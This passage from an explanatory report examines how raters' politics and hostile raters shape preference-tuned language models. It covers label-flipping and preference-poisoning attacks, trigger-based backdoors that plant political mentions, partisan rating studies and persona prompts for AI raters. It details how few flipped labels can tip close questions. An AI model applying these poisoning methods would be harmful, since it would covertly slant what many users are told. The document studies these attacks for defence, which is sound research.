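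People can accept most of this evidence and still be right to worry about the raters. Suppose a starting model argues against a higher minimum wage 80 percent of the time, and 55 percent of raters prefer the case for it. The starting model's lean is much stronger than the raters', but with beta, the weight on the drift penalty, at 0.1, the tuned model would argue for the increase 65 percent of the time. This is because a weak penalty amplifies the raters' majority but not the starting model's lean. The tuned model would still mostly argue against the increase only if the starting model were much more lopsided.

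The evidence for other causes also doesn't rule out an effect from labels. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, enough labels brought Llama and Gemma close together. Companies that give raters political instructions evidently expect their labels to change the model. Raters are also easier to replace than a base model, which takes months and a lot of money to train.

Which cause looks biggest depends on the comparison. Two companies' chatbots differ in their training text, rules and raters, so the raters may explain only a little of the gap between them. When one company retunes the same base model under the same rules but with new raters, those raters could account for nearly all of the change.

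An average across many questions can also hide a large effect on one of them. The starting model may be evenly divided, and so easily swayed, on a new controversy that its training text barely covered. A group of raters could then decide what the model tells millions of people about that subject while barely changing its overall political score.

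## The view that a few hostile raters can steer the model

The raters whose labels determine what a model says about a new controversy may be insincere. Security researchers worry that a few people could give false labels on one subject while rating everything else normally.

### Who could interfere

What a hostile rater can do depends on how much of the data they control. A hired rater judges answers that someone else has chosen, so they control only their labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, call this "arguably the most realistic scenario". An ordinary chatbot user also writes the prompts, so they can influence the answers they vote on, though they can't write them.

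Contributors to public datasets have the most freedom because they supply the prompts, answers and labels. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *Best-of-Venom* that developers commonly use such datasets to avoid the cost of hiring raters. One of the two datasets they tested took its labels from Reddit votes. Someone who broke into a finished dataset could also flip other people's labels.

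| Who | Controls prompts | Controls answers | Controls labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired rater | No | No | Their own |
| Chatbot user | Yes | Only through the prompt | Their own |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Yes | Yes | All those they contribute |
| Intruder who only flips labels | No | No | Anyone's |

Several of the experiments with the highest success rates gave the attacker control of the answers, so their results may not apply to a hired rater.

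### Why close questions are cheapest to tip

Suppose 100 honest raters compare the case for a higher minimum wage (A) with the case against it (B), and 55 of them choose A. Ten hostile raters who always choose B would bring the labels to a tie, 55 to 55. They would make up about 9 percent of the enlarged pool. If 90 of the honest raters had chosen A, a tie would take 80 hostile raters, or 44 percent of the pool. In general, when a share p of the honest raters choose A, the hostile share needed for a tie is

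1 − 1 / (2p)

Hostile raters can change the model well before they reach a tie. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that the starting model gives both answers equally often and that training reaches the optimum with beta at 0.1.

| Honest raters who choose A | Hostile share needed for a tie | Model chooses A, no hostile raters | Model chooses A, 5% hostile | Model chooses A, 15% hostile |
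| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 9% | 88% | 71% | 21% |
| 60% | 17% | 98% | 94% | 60% |
| 70% | 29% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 90% | 44% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A pool with 5 percent hostile raters moves the model by 17 points on the closest question and has almost no effect where honest raters largely agree. The 17-point shift is partly due to the low beta. With beta at 1, the same raters would move the model by less than three points on that question.

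Flipping an existing label shifts the split more than adding a new one. An intruder could tie the 55 to 45 split by flipping five labels, because each flip takes one label from A and gives it to B.

A few votes can change a close result on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing models, ranks those models with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, changed which model came first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and in both removed votes the runner-up had unexpectedly lost to a much smaller model. These votes were not being used to train a model, but reward models use the same formula.

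### A small share of the data can dominate one subject

Poisoning rates are usually given as a share of the whole dataset, which can understate an attack on a single topic. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labels, of which 200 concern a recent local controversy, and honest raters favour A over B by 110 to 90. Adding 20 false labels for B, or 0.02 percent of the dataset, would produce a tie. Adding 100, or 0.1 percent, would make the tuned model give B more than 99 percent of the time, under the same assumptions as in the table.

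The other 99,800 labels offer little protection if they are about cooking or code. Labels on related political topics would offer some, because a reward model generalises across related topics.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of imbalance in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They trained two small models on 13,300 example answers, of which 12,000 taught general skills and 1,300 dealt with harmless questions about sensitive subjects. To make the models refuse questions on two of those subjects, they poisoned 266 examples, which were 2 percent of the total but about a fifth of the sensitive portion. One model then refused 92 percent of new questions on the two subjects, and the other refused nearly all of them. However, this experiment used example answers, and the researchers found preference labels much harder to poison.

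### Early attacks on preference data

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) imagined a hired rater who wants a chatbot to write longer answers, which cost more because companies often charge by length. Their attack, RankPoison, flipped 5 percent of the labels used to train a seven-billion-parameter model. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than an unpoisoned one for 73 percent of prompts. When the same share of labels was chosen less carefully, the figure was 57 percent.

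The unpoisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in 42 percent of test pairs, and RankPoison raised that to 50 percent. Because the split was already close to even, the result is consistent with the idea that a few labels can tip a close preference. But the attack worked best when the researchers could search the whole dataset for labels to flip, and a hired rater would normally see only their own tasks.

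Baumgärtner and colleagues tested whether a more powerful attacker, one who contributes to a dataset, could make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject. Their six subjects included refugees, the anti-fascist movement Antifa, and Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other reproductive health care. They added false preference pairs equal to 1 to 5 percent of two public datasets, then trained an 11-billion-parameter model. They counted an attempt as successful if the planted opinion became more common during training and ended up in at least 10 percent of answers.

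By that standard, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. Ten of the attempts to plant praise got it into at least 95 percent of answers, even when the question had nothing to do with the subject, so anyone trying out such a model would notice. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3 percent of answers.

The researchers also poisoned the example answers the model learned from before the reward model scored anything. They estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the starting model already produced the desired kind of mention more than about 5 percent of the time. This agrees with the tuning formula, in which a very low starting probability limits how far a reward can raise an answer's probability.

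### PoisonBench

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of models, testing 22 open models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters in eight scenarios. Four scenarios taught a model to mention a company or a political subject whenever a prompt contained a trigger, a word or topic that switches on planted behaviour. The other four made triggered answers less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions. The researchers trained the models with DPO, using a poisoning rate of 3 percent for the planted mentions and 5 percent for the drops in quality.

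The table covers the two political subjects for eight of the models. It shows, in percentage points, how much more often poisoned models mentioned the subject in triggered answers than models trained on clean data did.

| Model | Trump | Immigration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 96 | 72 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 41 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 84 | 80 |
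| Qwen-2.5-32B | 77 | 19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2 | 0 |

The increase, averaged over the two companies and two political subjects, ranged from less than 1 point for Yi-1.5-9B to about 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The larger Llama 2 model almost entirely resisted the Trump attack that had worked on the smaller one, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was far more vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter one. Without the trigger, most poisoned models behaved almost normally. The attacks on quality reduced helpfulness and instruction-following much more than truthfulness or honesty.

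Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate and found that the logarithm of how often a model mentioned the subject rose roughly linearly with it. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can have a substantial effect. But this relationship means that mentions increase slowly at first and then much faster. Their fitted formula for Qwen-1.5-14B implies that the model would mention Trump in about 0.3 percent of answers with no poisoning, 2 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and 71 percent at a rate of 3 percent.

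PoisonBench is weaker evidence about political bias than its subjects suggest. It measured whether a model mentioned Trump or immigration, and a model can mention either without taking a side. To plant those mentions, an attacker also had to be able to rewrite the answers.

### LLM Hypnosis

An ordinary user has much less control. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the model's responses. The study tuned Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 training examples, 10 percent of which came from this user. Its main training method learned from single up or down votes, so it didn't need pairs of answers.

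In one test, the hostile user tried to plant the claim that an invented animal was real. Tuning raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim over the truth from 5 percent to 51 or 65 percent, depending on how the user had written the prompts. When the user planted false financial news, the rate at which the model chose it rose from 34 to 81 percent. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the attack.

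These figures come from questions with two options. In open-ended answers, the model mostly reverted to what it had learned earlier. Even in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false claims appeared in only 16 percent of answers. DPO also produced a much smaller effect, about 11 percent in the two-option test and 5 percent in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main results, which seems an overstatement.

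Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60 percent of open-ended solutions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact. Hillel and colleagues did not test a political slant, but it may be more like the code than the invented animal, because a base model can often already argue either side, as Tam found with Llama.

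They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. A hundred examples of false financial news still produced a 73 percent success rate when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. They argue that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the false votes because most of it concerns other things. But one example in a hundred is still a large share. A company that trained on a million votes would need 10,000 from the hostile user to match it, and nobody has shown that a hundred would be enough at that scale.

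### How many flips an attack needs

An experiment shows what one attack achieved, while mathematical proofs can set a minimum for every attack of a certain kind, but only for simplified models.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds preference pairs to an existing dataset to force a particular behaviour. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, according to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). Nika and colleagues also found that when the attacker's target is far from the starting model, models trained with DPO tend to stay closer to the starting model than those trained with RLHF.

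Yang and colleagues analysed label flips under DPO and proved that the minimum number of flips grows at least in proportion to how strongly the original labels oppose the attacker's target. For a single pair of answers, this gives the tipping arithmetic again, with 5 flips per 100 labels when 55 percent of raters choose A and 40 when 90 percent do. A target close to what the honest labels already support generally takes fewer flips to reach, but not always, because the attacker can flip only comparisons that exist in the dataset, and these may not push the model in the direction the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attacker with a limited number of flips can succeed.

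The number of flips an attack needs also depends on the reward model's design. Kusaka and colleagues found that an attack can need fewer flips when the reward model uses few features, or measured properties of an answer, relative to the number of labels. Many different sets of labels then lead to the same reward model, so the attacker can choose the set that requires the fewest flips. In their tests, exploiting this reduced the flips in an existing attack by 20 to 30 percent on a dataset of about 161,000 pairs and by 8 to 13 percent on one of about 74,000, but made no difference on one of fewer than 4,000. Collecting more labels may therefore add less protection than the simple percentages suggest.

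*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, a 2026 paper on defending DPO, notes that misleading a model by adding pairs may take a large number of them, while an attacker who can choose which existing labels to flip may need to change only a small subset.

The proof that the number of added pairs must grow with the dataset can be consistent with Hillel and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though the two seem to conflict. Honest labels on the targeted question counteract false ones, so the more of them there are, the more false labels an attacker needs. Adding honest labels on unrelated subjects mostly doesn't raise that number.

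The attackers in these proofs know far more than a real rater would, including the contents of the dataset and how the developer will train on it. An attacker who knew less would probably need more flips than the minimum.

### Attacks that barely worked

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that poisoning preference labels had a much weaker effect than their poisoned example answers had. They poisoned 10 percent of the pairs in a DPO dataset so that the preferred answers expressed a negative view of artificial intelligence. On new prompts about AI, the share of answers expressing that view rose from 1 to 30 percent in Pythia-2.8B and from 1 to 7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

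Both models had nevertheless learned the planted preference. In about 99 percent of the poisoned training pairs, they gave the negative answer a higher probability than the other answer. But a model doesn't necessarily write the answer it ranks higher. The probability of a negative answer could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, overtaking that of the other answer, and the model would still almost always write something else. Wu and colleagues ran each test only once, so chance may account for some of the difference between the two models.

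*DPOison-VL* (2026), from the same month, describes a more durable attack on a two-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. With 8 percent of the preference data poisoned, the attack stayed effective through five passes over the training data. On two of the three tasks, its success rate was already high by the second pass. Wu and colleagues used only one pass, which may explain part of the difference in results, but the models and the planted answers also differed.

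Results are also mixed for backdoors that disable safety training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that poisoning 5 percent of a reward model's data had no meaningful effect on its own, but worked when an earlier training stage was also poisoned.

### Small models and easy access

These experiments used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest in PoisonBench had 32 billion parameters, and most of the others had fewer than 15 billion. Larger models resisted poisoning better in some model families and worse in others, so the results don't support a confident prediction about models larger than those tested. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may also have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

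Access to the right tasks is a bigger problem for the attacker. If 10,000 contractors all rated the same close question, moving the result from 55 percent to a tie would take more than 900 hostile raters. If only 40 people rated it, four would be enough, but those four would have to get that question. OpenAI's Project Lily contractors choose tasks from a dashboard, which could help hostile raters if the dashboard shows each task's subject in advance.

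The contractor who admitted to sabotage may have been right to doubt that it made much difference, if the false labels were scattered across many subjects. The same number of false labels could matter much more if they all concerned one subject that few other people had rated.

None of these experiments tested a political question on which honest raters were almost evenly divided, where, according to the arithmetic, an attacker should need the fewest hostile labels. Baumgärtner and colleagues came closest by planting praise and criticism of political subjects, but their attacker also wrote the answers. A direct test would take honest labels from liberals and conservatives on the same pairs of answers, flip a known share of them, and measure how far the tuned model moved.

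## Whether liberals and conservatives rate differently, and whether models learn the difference

The political mix of a pool matters only if liberals and conservatives give different labels. The split in the minimum-wage example was an assumed 50 percentage points. In real studies, the split depends on what the raters judge and is often much smaller.

### Which tasks divide raters by party

Political scientists also worry about this, because they pay people to label texts and images for research. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), an article in The Journal of Politics, examines a set of images from the United States and a set of texts from the Netherlands. In both, across a range of tasks, raters' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels. *Whose truth is it anyway* describes a Dutch experiment, closely replicated in the United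 States, in which raters judged political stances. The raters' own ideology and political knowledge could affect their judgments.

But a politically charged subject doesn't always produce a partisan split. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 YouTube comments about COVID-19 vaccination and had one Democrat, one Republican and one independent answer three questions about each. The table shows the p-value, which is the probability of a difference between the parties at least as large as the observed one if party had no effect. It also shows how well Democrats and Republicans agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

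| Question | p-value for a party difference | Agreement between Democrats and Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose experience does the comment describe? | 0.0001 | 0.51 |
| Did that person have the vaccine? | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Does the comment express regret? | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The difference between Democrats and Republicans was statistically significant only on the first question, and even there it was tiny. With about 6,000 labels, the test result implies an association between party and label of roughly 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups also agreed more on this question than on the other two.

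The test compares how often each party used a label overall, so the other two results don't show that Democrats and Republicans agreed on individual comments. They could have found regret equally often but in different comments, and their agreement of 0.42 is low enough to allow many such differences. Each comment had only one rater from each party, so the data can't show whether two Democrats would have agreed more.

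Raters seem to divide more over comments about a social group than over comments about vaccines. *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) used the same three-party design for 3,750 comments on news videos about LGBTQ+ people. Raters decided whether each comment was positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant to that community, and their choices were strongly associated with their politics. Deciding what counts as support or hostility leaves more room for raters' own values than working out what a commenter was reporting, which is mostly what the vaccine raters had to do.

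Pofcher and colleagues also trained a separate model on each party's labels. The models differed considerably in how they classified new comments, so a model can learn a partisan difference from labels. But these models only classified text, and the preferences a chatbot learns may have little visible effect on what it writes.

### Where Democrats and Republicans agree about chatbots

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked Americans to compare chatbots' anonymous answers on political topics side by side and say which way each one leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements of 24 models on 30 topics.

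Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on the direction of AI models' political slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Raters perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they could not distinguish from neutral.

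One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba argued for abolishing it because execution allows no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw that answer as left-leaning. They preferred answers that models wrote when told to be neutral, such as one from a Google model that gave strong arguments for both sides.

The researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025 with newer models. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Republicans again saw the most left slant, while Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models. The essay also reports how people rated the answers' quality, which is closer to what a preference label records. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than other people did, but both groups, like independents, rated answers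 without a slant highest.

If paid raters behave like these survey respondents, a pool's political mix should matter most when raters see only one-sided answers. If one answer is balanced, raters from both parties may choose it, as respondents did in the earlier example with three minimum-wage answers. This makes it harder to attribute the left lean of finished chatbots to raters rewarding their own side. Either the raters differed from these respondents, or they rarely saw a balanced answer, or the lean came from somewhere else.

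The preference for balance may be weaker in ordinary rating work. These respondents had to think about slant, but a contractor who only has to pick the better answer may not consider it. People may also call an answer unslanted because they agree with it. The study measured opinions of finished models and did not train any model on those opinions.

### Separate models for liberal and conservative ratings

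Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took that second step in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, through the research platform Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings.

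The prompts were all about gender and came from existing collections. Some were written to provoke bad answers. The researchers had a seven-billion-parameter model without the usual safety filters write the responses. They gave it no special instruction for some answers and told it to write others as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. The raters therefore saw both openly sexist answers and carefully supportive ones.

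The researchers estimated how politics affected ratings, adjusting for country, gender, age and ethnicity. The table compares conservatives with liberals. An odds ratio above 1 means conservatives were more likely to agree that an answer had the listed quality.

| Quality | Odds ratio | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 1.279 | 0.006 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.271 | 0.01 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.039 | 0.67 |
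| Helpfulness | 1.004 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | 0.941 | 0.50 |

According to the paper's abstract, conservatives rated answers 27.9 percent higher on emotional awareness, but the detailed results attach that figure to sensitivity and give 27.1 percent for emotional awareness. Both figures describe odds, so "27.9 percent higher" would be misleading for either quality. If 40 percent of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.271 would mean that about 46 percent of conservatives agreed.

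Even those two differences are somewhat uncertain. The researchers estimated 14 demographic effects for each of the five qualities, or 70 in all. Seven had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, while three or four would be expected by chance alone. The two political effects are among the less certain of the seven.

The lack of a difference on toxicity is a little surprising, because an earlier study of similar material found one. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) had 109 people label sexist and misogynistic hate speech, and their political leanings affected how readily they applied the label. "Hate speech" may be a more politically loaded term than "toxicity", which Ali and colleagues defined for their raters as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups.

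To find out what a model would learn, Ali and colleagues used DPO to tune seven open models with between one billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and another on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then classified each of the tuned models' answers as emotionally aware or not.

Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on it. Across the seven models, the difference was 0.049 (p = 0.010), or about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity.

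### Why the more generous raters did not produce the higher score

DPO uses only the ranking of two answers, so it ignores how generous a group of raters is. Suppose liberals rate a gentle answer 4 out of 5 for emotional awareness and a blunt one 2, while conservatives rate them 5 and 3. The conservatives' average is one point higher, but both groups prefer the gentle answer, so a model would learn the same thing from each.

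Now suppose conservatives give the gentle answer 4 and the blunt one 5. Their average is higher still, but a model trained on their ratings would learn to be blunt. The two findings can both be true because the first concerns the average rating and the second depends on which answers raters scored higher.

Liberals and conservatives could give the same average toxicity rating and still rank the answers in opposite orders. The researchers chose emotional awareness for their political comparison because the average ratings differed there, and they didn't test any model trained on only one party's toxicity ratings. So the study doesn't show whether training on liberals' toxicity ratings would produce a different model from training on conservatives' ratings.

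The higher score has several possible explanations. Liberals may have ranked more empathetic answers first. Conservatives may have given high marks to so many answers that their ratings showed fewer clear preferences. Some answers were written in the voice of a Republican voter, and conservatives might have found those in particular more emotionally aware. The analysis adjusted for the instruction behind each answer, but it did not test whether liberals and conservatives reacted differently to each instruction.

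Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have rated emotional awareness more as liberals would. Pofcher and colleagues found that language models not specially trained for their task agreed more with liberal raters than with conservative ones. If GPT-4o-mini has the same tendency, the experiment may partly have measured how closely its ratings match those of liberals. Conservatives judging the same answers might have found their own version more emotionally aware.

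A similar reversal appeared for ethnicity. Black raters had 44 percent higher odds than White raters of calling an answer emotionally aware, but models trained on White raters' judgements scored 0.046 higher. This could mean that strict raters draw sharper distinctions, or that the AI judge favoured liberal and White raters' idea of emotional awareness. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

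### Disagreement within each camp

Liberals and conservatives also disagreed a good deal among themselves. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the amount that would result if their ratings were matched up at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Liberals judging the same answer therefore disagreed with each other 61 percent as much as chance would predict, and conservatives 67 percent as much.

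Some of this is probably noise of the kind Ghafouri and colleagues found when people rated the same exchange twice. Some must come from differences among people who share a label such as "conservative". The conservatives in this study included Germans and Americans, and the researchers combined people who called themselves "conservative" with those who chose "rather conservative". Knowing a rater's politics helps fairly little in predicting how that person will rate a particular answer.

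Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling this disagreement when turning the toxicity ratings into training data, this time using everyone's ratings. The table shows how much each one changed toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the untuned models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
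| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's judgement | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information, which developers lose when they let the majority decide.

The amount of data could explain part of the result. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 different answers, so keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as combining them by vote. Keeping only the answers on which raters fully agreed would have left roughly 260, because raters differed on about 85 percent of them.

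The amount of data can't explain all of the differences, because averaging also left one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting was at a disadvantage because there were only about three raters per answer and five points on the scale. All three raters could easily choose different points, and the researchers broke such ties at random. A majority vote would then amount to picking one rater, which may be why majority voting and picking one rater had such similar results. Majority voting might have done much better with 50 raters.

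Using a scale with fewer points also made training less effective. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data. Still, the results fit the earlier concern about reducing ratings to a choice between A and B.

Majority voting can also reduce a political minority's influence on the model, an effect this experiment did not measure. Suppose 55 percent of a large pool prefer answer A, and the developer replaces each panel of three ratings with its majority choice. The share of labels for A rises to about 57.5 percent. With beta at 0.1 and an evenly split starting model, the tuned model would give A 95 percent of the time, instead of 88 percent without voting. Larger panels would exaggerate the majority further. Keeping every rating avoids this exaggeration, but tuning would still amplify the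 majority's preference.

### How far the evidence reaches

Replacing all the liberal raters with conservatives changed the score by only five points, while replacing 40 of every 100 raters in the minimum-wage example moved the tuned model by almost 88. These figures don't contradict each other, because the example assumed a much sharper disagreement and ideal training. But the difference is a reason not to treat the example's arithmetic as a forecast.

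Tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by 0.083 over the untuned models, so the gap of about 0.05 between the liberal and conservative versions was more than half as large as that gain. For toxicity, the choice between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, compared with 0.035 for the choice between women's and men's ratings. The developer's method mattered more than the raters' gender, which gives some support to those who blame causes other than the raters.

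The result held across seven models, but all seven learned from the same people's ratings. Only 208 of the 1,095 participants were conservatives, compared with 587 liberals. Each participant rated five answers, so there were at most 1,040 conservative ratings of emotional awareness. Testing more models shows that the result isn't specific to one model, but not that the models would have learned the same thing from another 208 conservatives.

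The study's subject matter is also narrow. Gender is politically contested, but emotional awareness is not a political position. A model could become more sympathetic towards users without changing what it tells them about abortion, taxes or immigration. The study shows that ratings from different political groups can change a model's manner, but it doesn't show that they change its politics.

The AI judge adds more uncertainty. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85 percent agreement. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over many answers, but a consistent preference for one camp's style would not, and 50 answers are too few to rule out a preference large enough to shift the results by five points. Hall reports that language models' ratings of political slant often differ from Americans' ratings, which is another reason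 to use human judges from both parties.

The models were small and, by late 2026, far behind the best. Two of the seven scored about 24 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also chose "uncensored" models, which lack the usual refusals. A commercial model goes through many more stages of training, any of which could strengthen or hide a difference between groups of raters. No developer appears to have published a comparable test on a frontier model, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

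### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would use political questions and ask raters which answer is better, which is what developers ask them. Each question would need a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning one and a balanced one. Liberals and conservatives from one country would all compare the same answers. Questions about cooking or code could serve as a check, since the two groups should mostly agree on those.

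The researchers would then tune copies of one base model, keeping the number of labels and the value of beta the same. One copy would learn only from liberals' labels, another only from conservatives' labels, and others from mixtures, such as 70 percent liberals and 30 percent conservatives. The mixtures would show whether a small change in the pool produces a large change in the model.

Any two groups of raters will produce slightly different models, so the experiment would also need control groups chosen without regard to politics. The researchers could repeatedly split the same raters into random halves and tune a model on each half. If the liberal and conservative models differed no more than the models from random halves, the raters' politics would have had no detectable effect. Ali and colleagues' comparison lacked this control.

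Newly recruited liberals and conservatives should judge the trained models' open-ended answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could rate each answer's political lean and quality. That would avoid relying on an AI judge and show whether each camp prefers the model trained on its own side's labels.

To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50 percent support for an answer in one party and 55 percent in the other, researchers would need about 1,600 raters from each party to compare the same pair of answers. Pooling many questions would reduce the number needed for an overall estimate, but not for any single question. A gap that small is worth looking for because, with beta at 0.1, it works out to a 38-point difference between the two tuned models.

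A frontier developer could run a cheaper version with the raters it already has. It would ask them confidentially about their politics and train a separate reward model on each camp's labels. Comparing the two models' reward gaps on political questions would show how much the raters' politics affects the scores, before the developer spends anything on tuning a full model. The developer could publish those gaps without releasing any rater's labels.

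## Whether persona prompts reproduce the ratings of real partisans

Recruiting 1,600 conservatives to compare one pair of answers takes time and money. A developer could instead use persona prompts to get labels from as many imaginary conservatives as it likes. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024), in *Personas with Attitudes*, drew on a collection of more than a billion short personas that language models had written. One of them, after the researchers added a political label, was "a conservative receptionist at a boutique hotel who hates fake news". A persona prompt based on it could read:

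> Judge as a conservative receptionist at a boutique hotel would. Which of these two answers is better, A or B?

Persona prompts appeal to developers partly because they are supposed to make an AI rater's labels vary, as the labels of a group of people would. Without a persona, the rater tends to give an item the same label every time, so a developer may learn little more from a thousand of its labels than from one.

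An AI rater given a conservative persona may ignore it, or may follow it but choose answers that real conservatives would not. The evidence that personas change labels is much stronger than the evidence that the changed labels match real partisans' ratings.

### Personas do change labels

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models take a 62-question political quiz while playing each of 200,000 personas. For each model, they picked personas whose answers were extreme and had the model label hateful content while playing them. The three text-only models were about as accurate with personas as without them.

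Accuracy was stable, but the results still had a political pattern. The researchers also used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all labelled hateful in the original dataset. The table shows how many of these posts each of two versions of Llama 3.1 classified as hateful.

| Group attacked | 8B, left persona | 8B, right persona | 70B, left persona | 70B, right persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
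| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |

With the smaller model, left-wing personas labeled more content as hateful regardless of its target, while with the larger model, personas on each side were more likely to label content as hateful when it targeted their own side. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) describes a similar change inside language models. Under a liberal persona, words that the models placed closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good", and under a conservative persona the same was true of words closer to "conservative".

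Civelli and colleagues chose personas that had already pushed the same model to extreme quiz answers, so ordinary descriptions would probably have less effect. In Fröhling and colleagues' study of two seven-billion-parameter models, a thousand personas produced more varied toxicity labels than a thousand runs without a persona. Repeating a persona gave similar results each time, so the variety wasn't random. But adding the word "conservative" to otherwise neutral personas barely changed the average rating. On racist posts about Black people, one model's conservative personas gave slightly lower toxicity ratings than its Black personas, which fits earlier findings about human raters, but the other model's conservative personas gave slightly higher ratings than its Black personas.

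The personas with the most unusual labels often differed in temperament, and their descriptions used words such as "competitive" or "skeptical". A varied set of personas can therefore lack political variety. Reward models may be even harder to steer, since Elle found that a short self-description barely changed which opinions they rewarded.

### A party's name can be enough

AI raters also react to politics when they aren't given a persona. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated an earlier experiment with four models from OpenAI and Meta. In the original, ten people read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. Some statements named a randomly chosen party as the speaker.

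Attributing a statement to the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call it positive, and attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. The names of the two centrist parties also shifted the models' labels, whereas the human raters reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers used the same statistical method for people and models, the Greens' name raised positive labels by 22 points among people and about 46 among the models. The 13.9-point estimate comes from a more cautious method.

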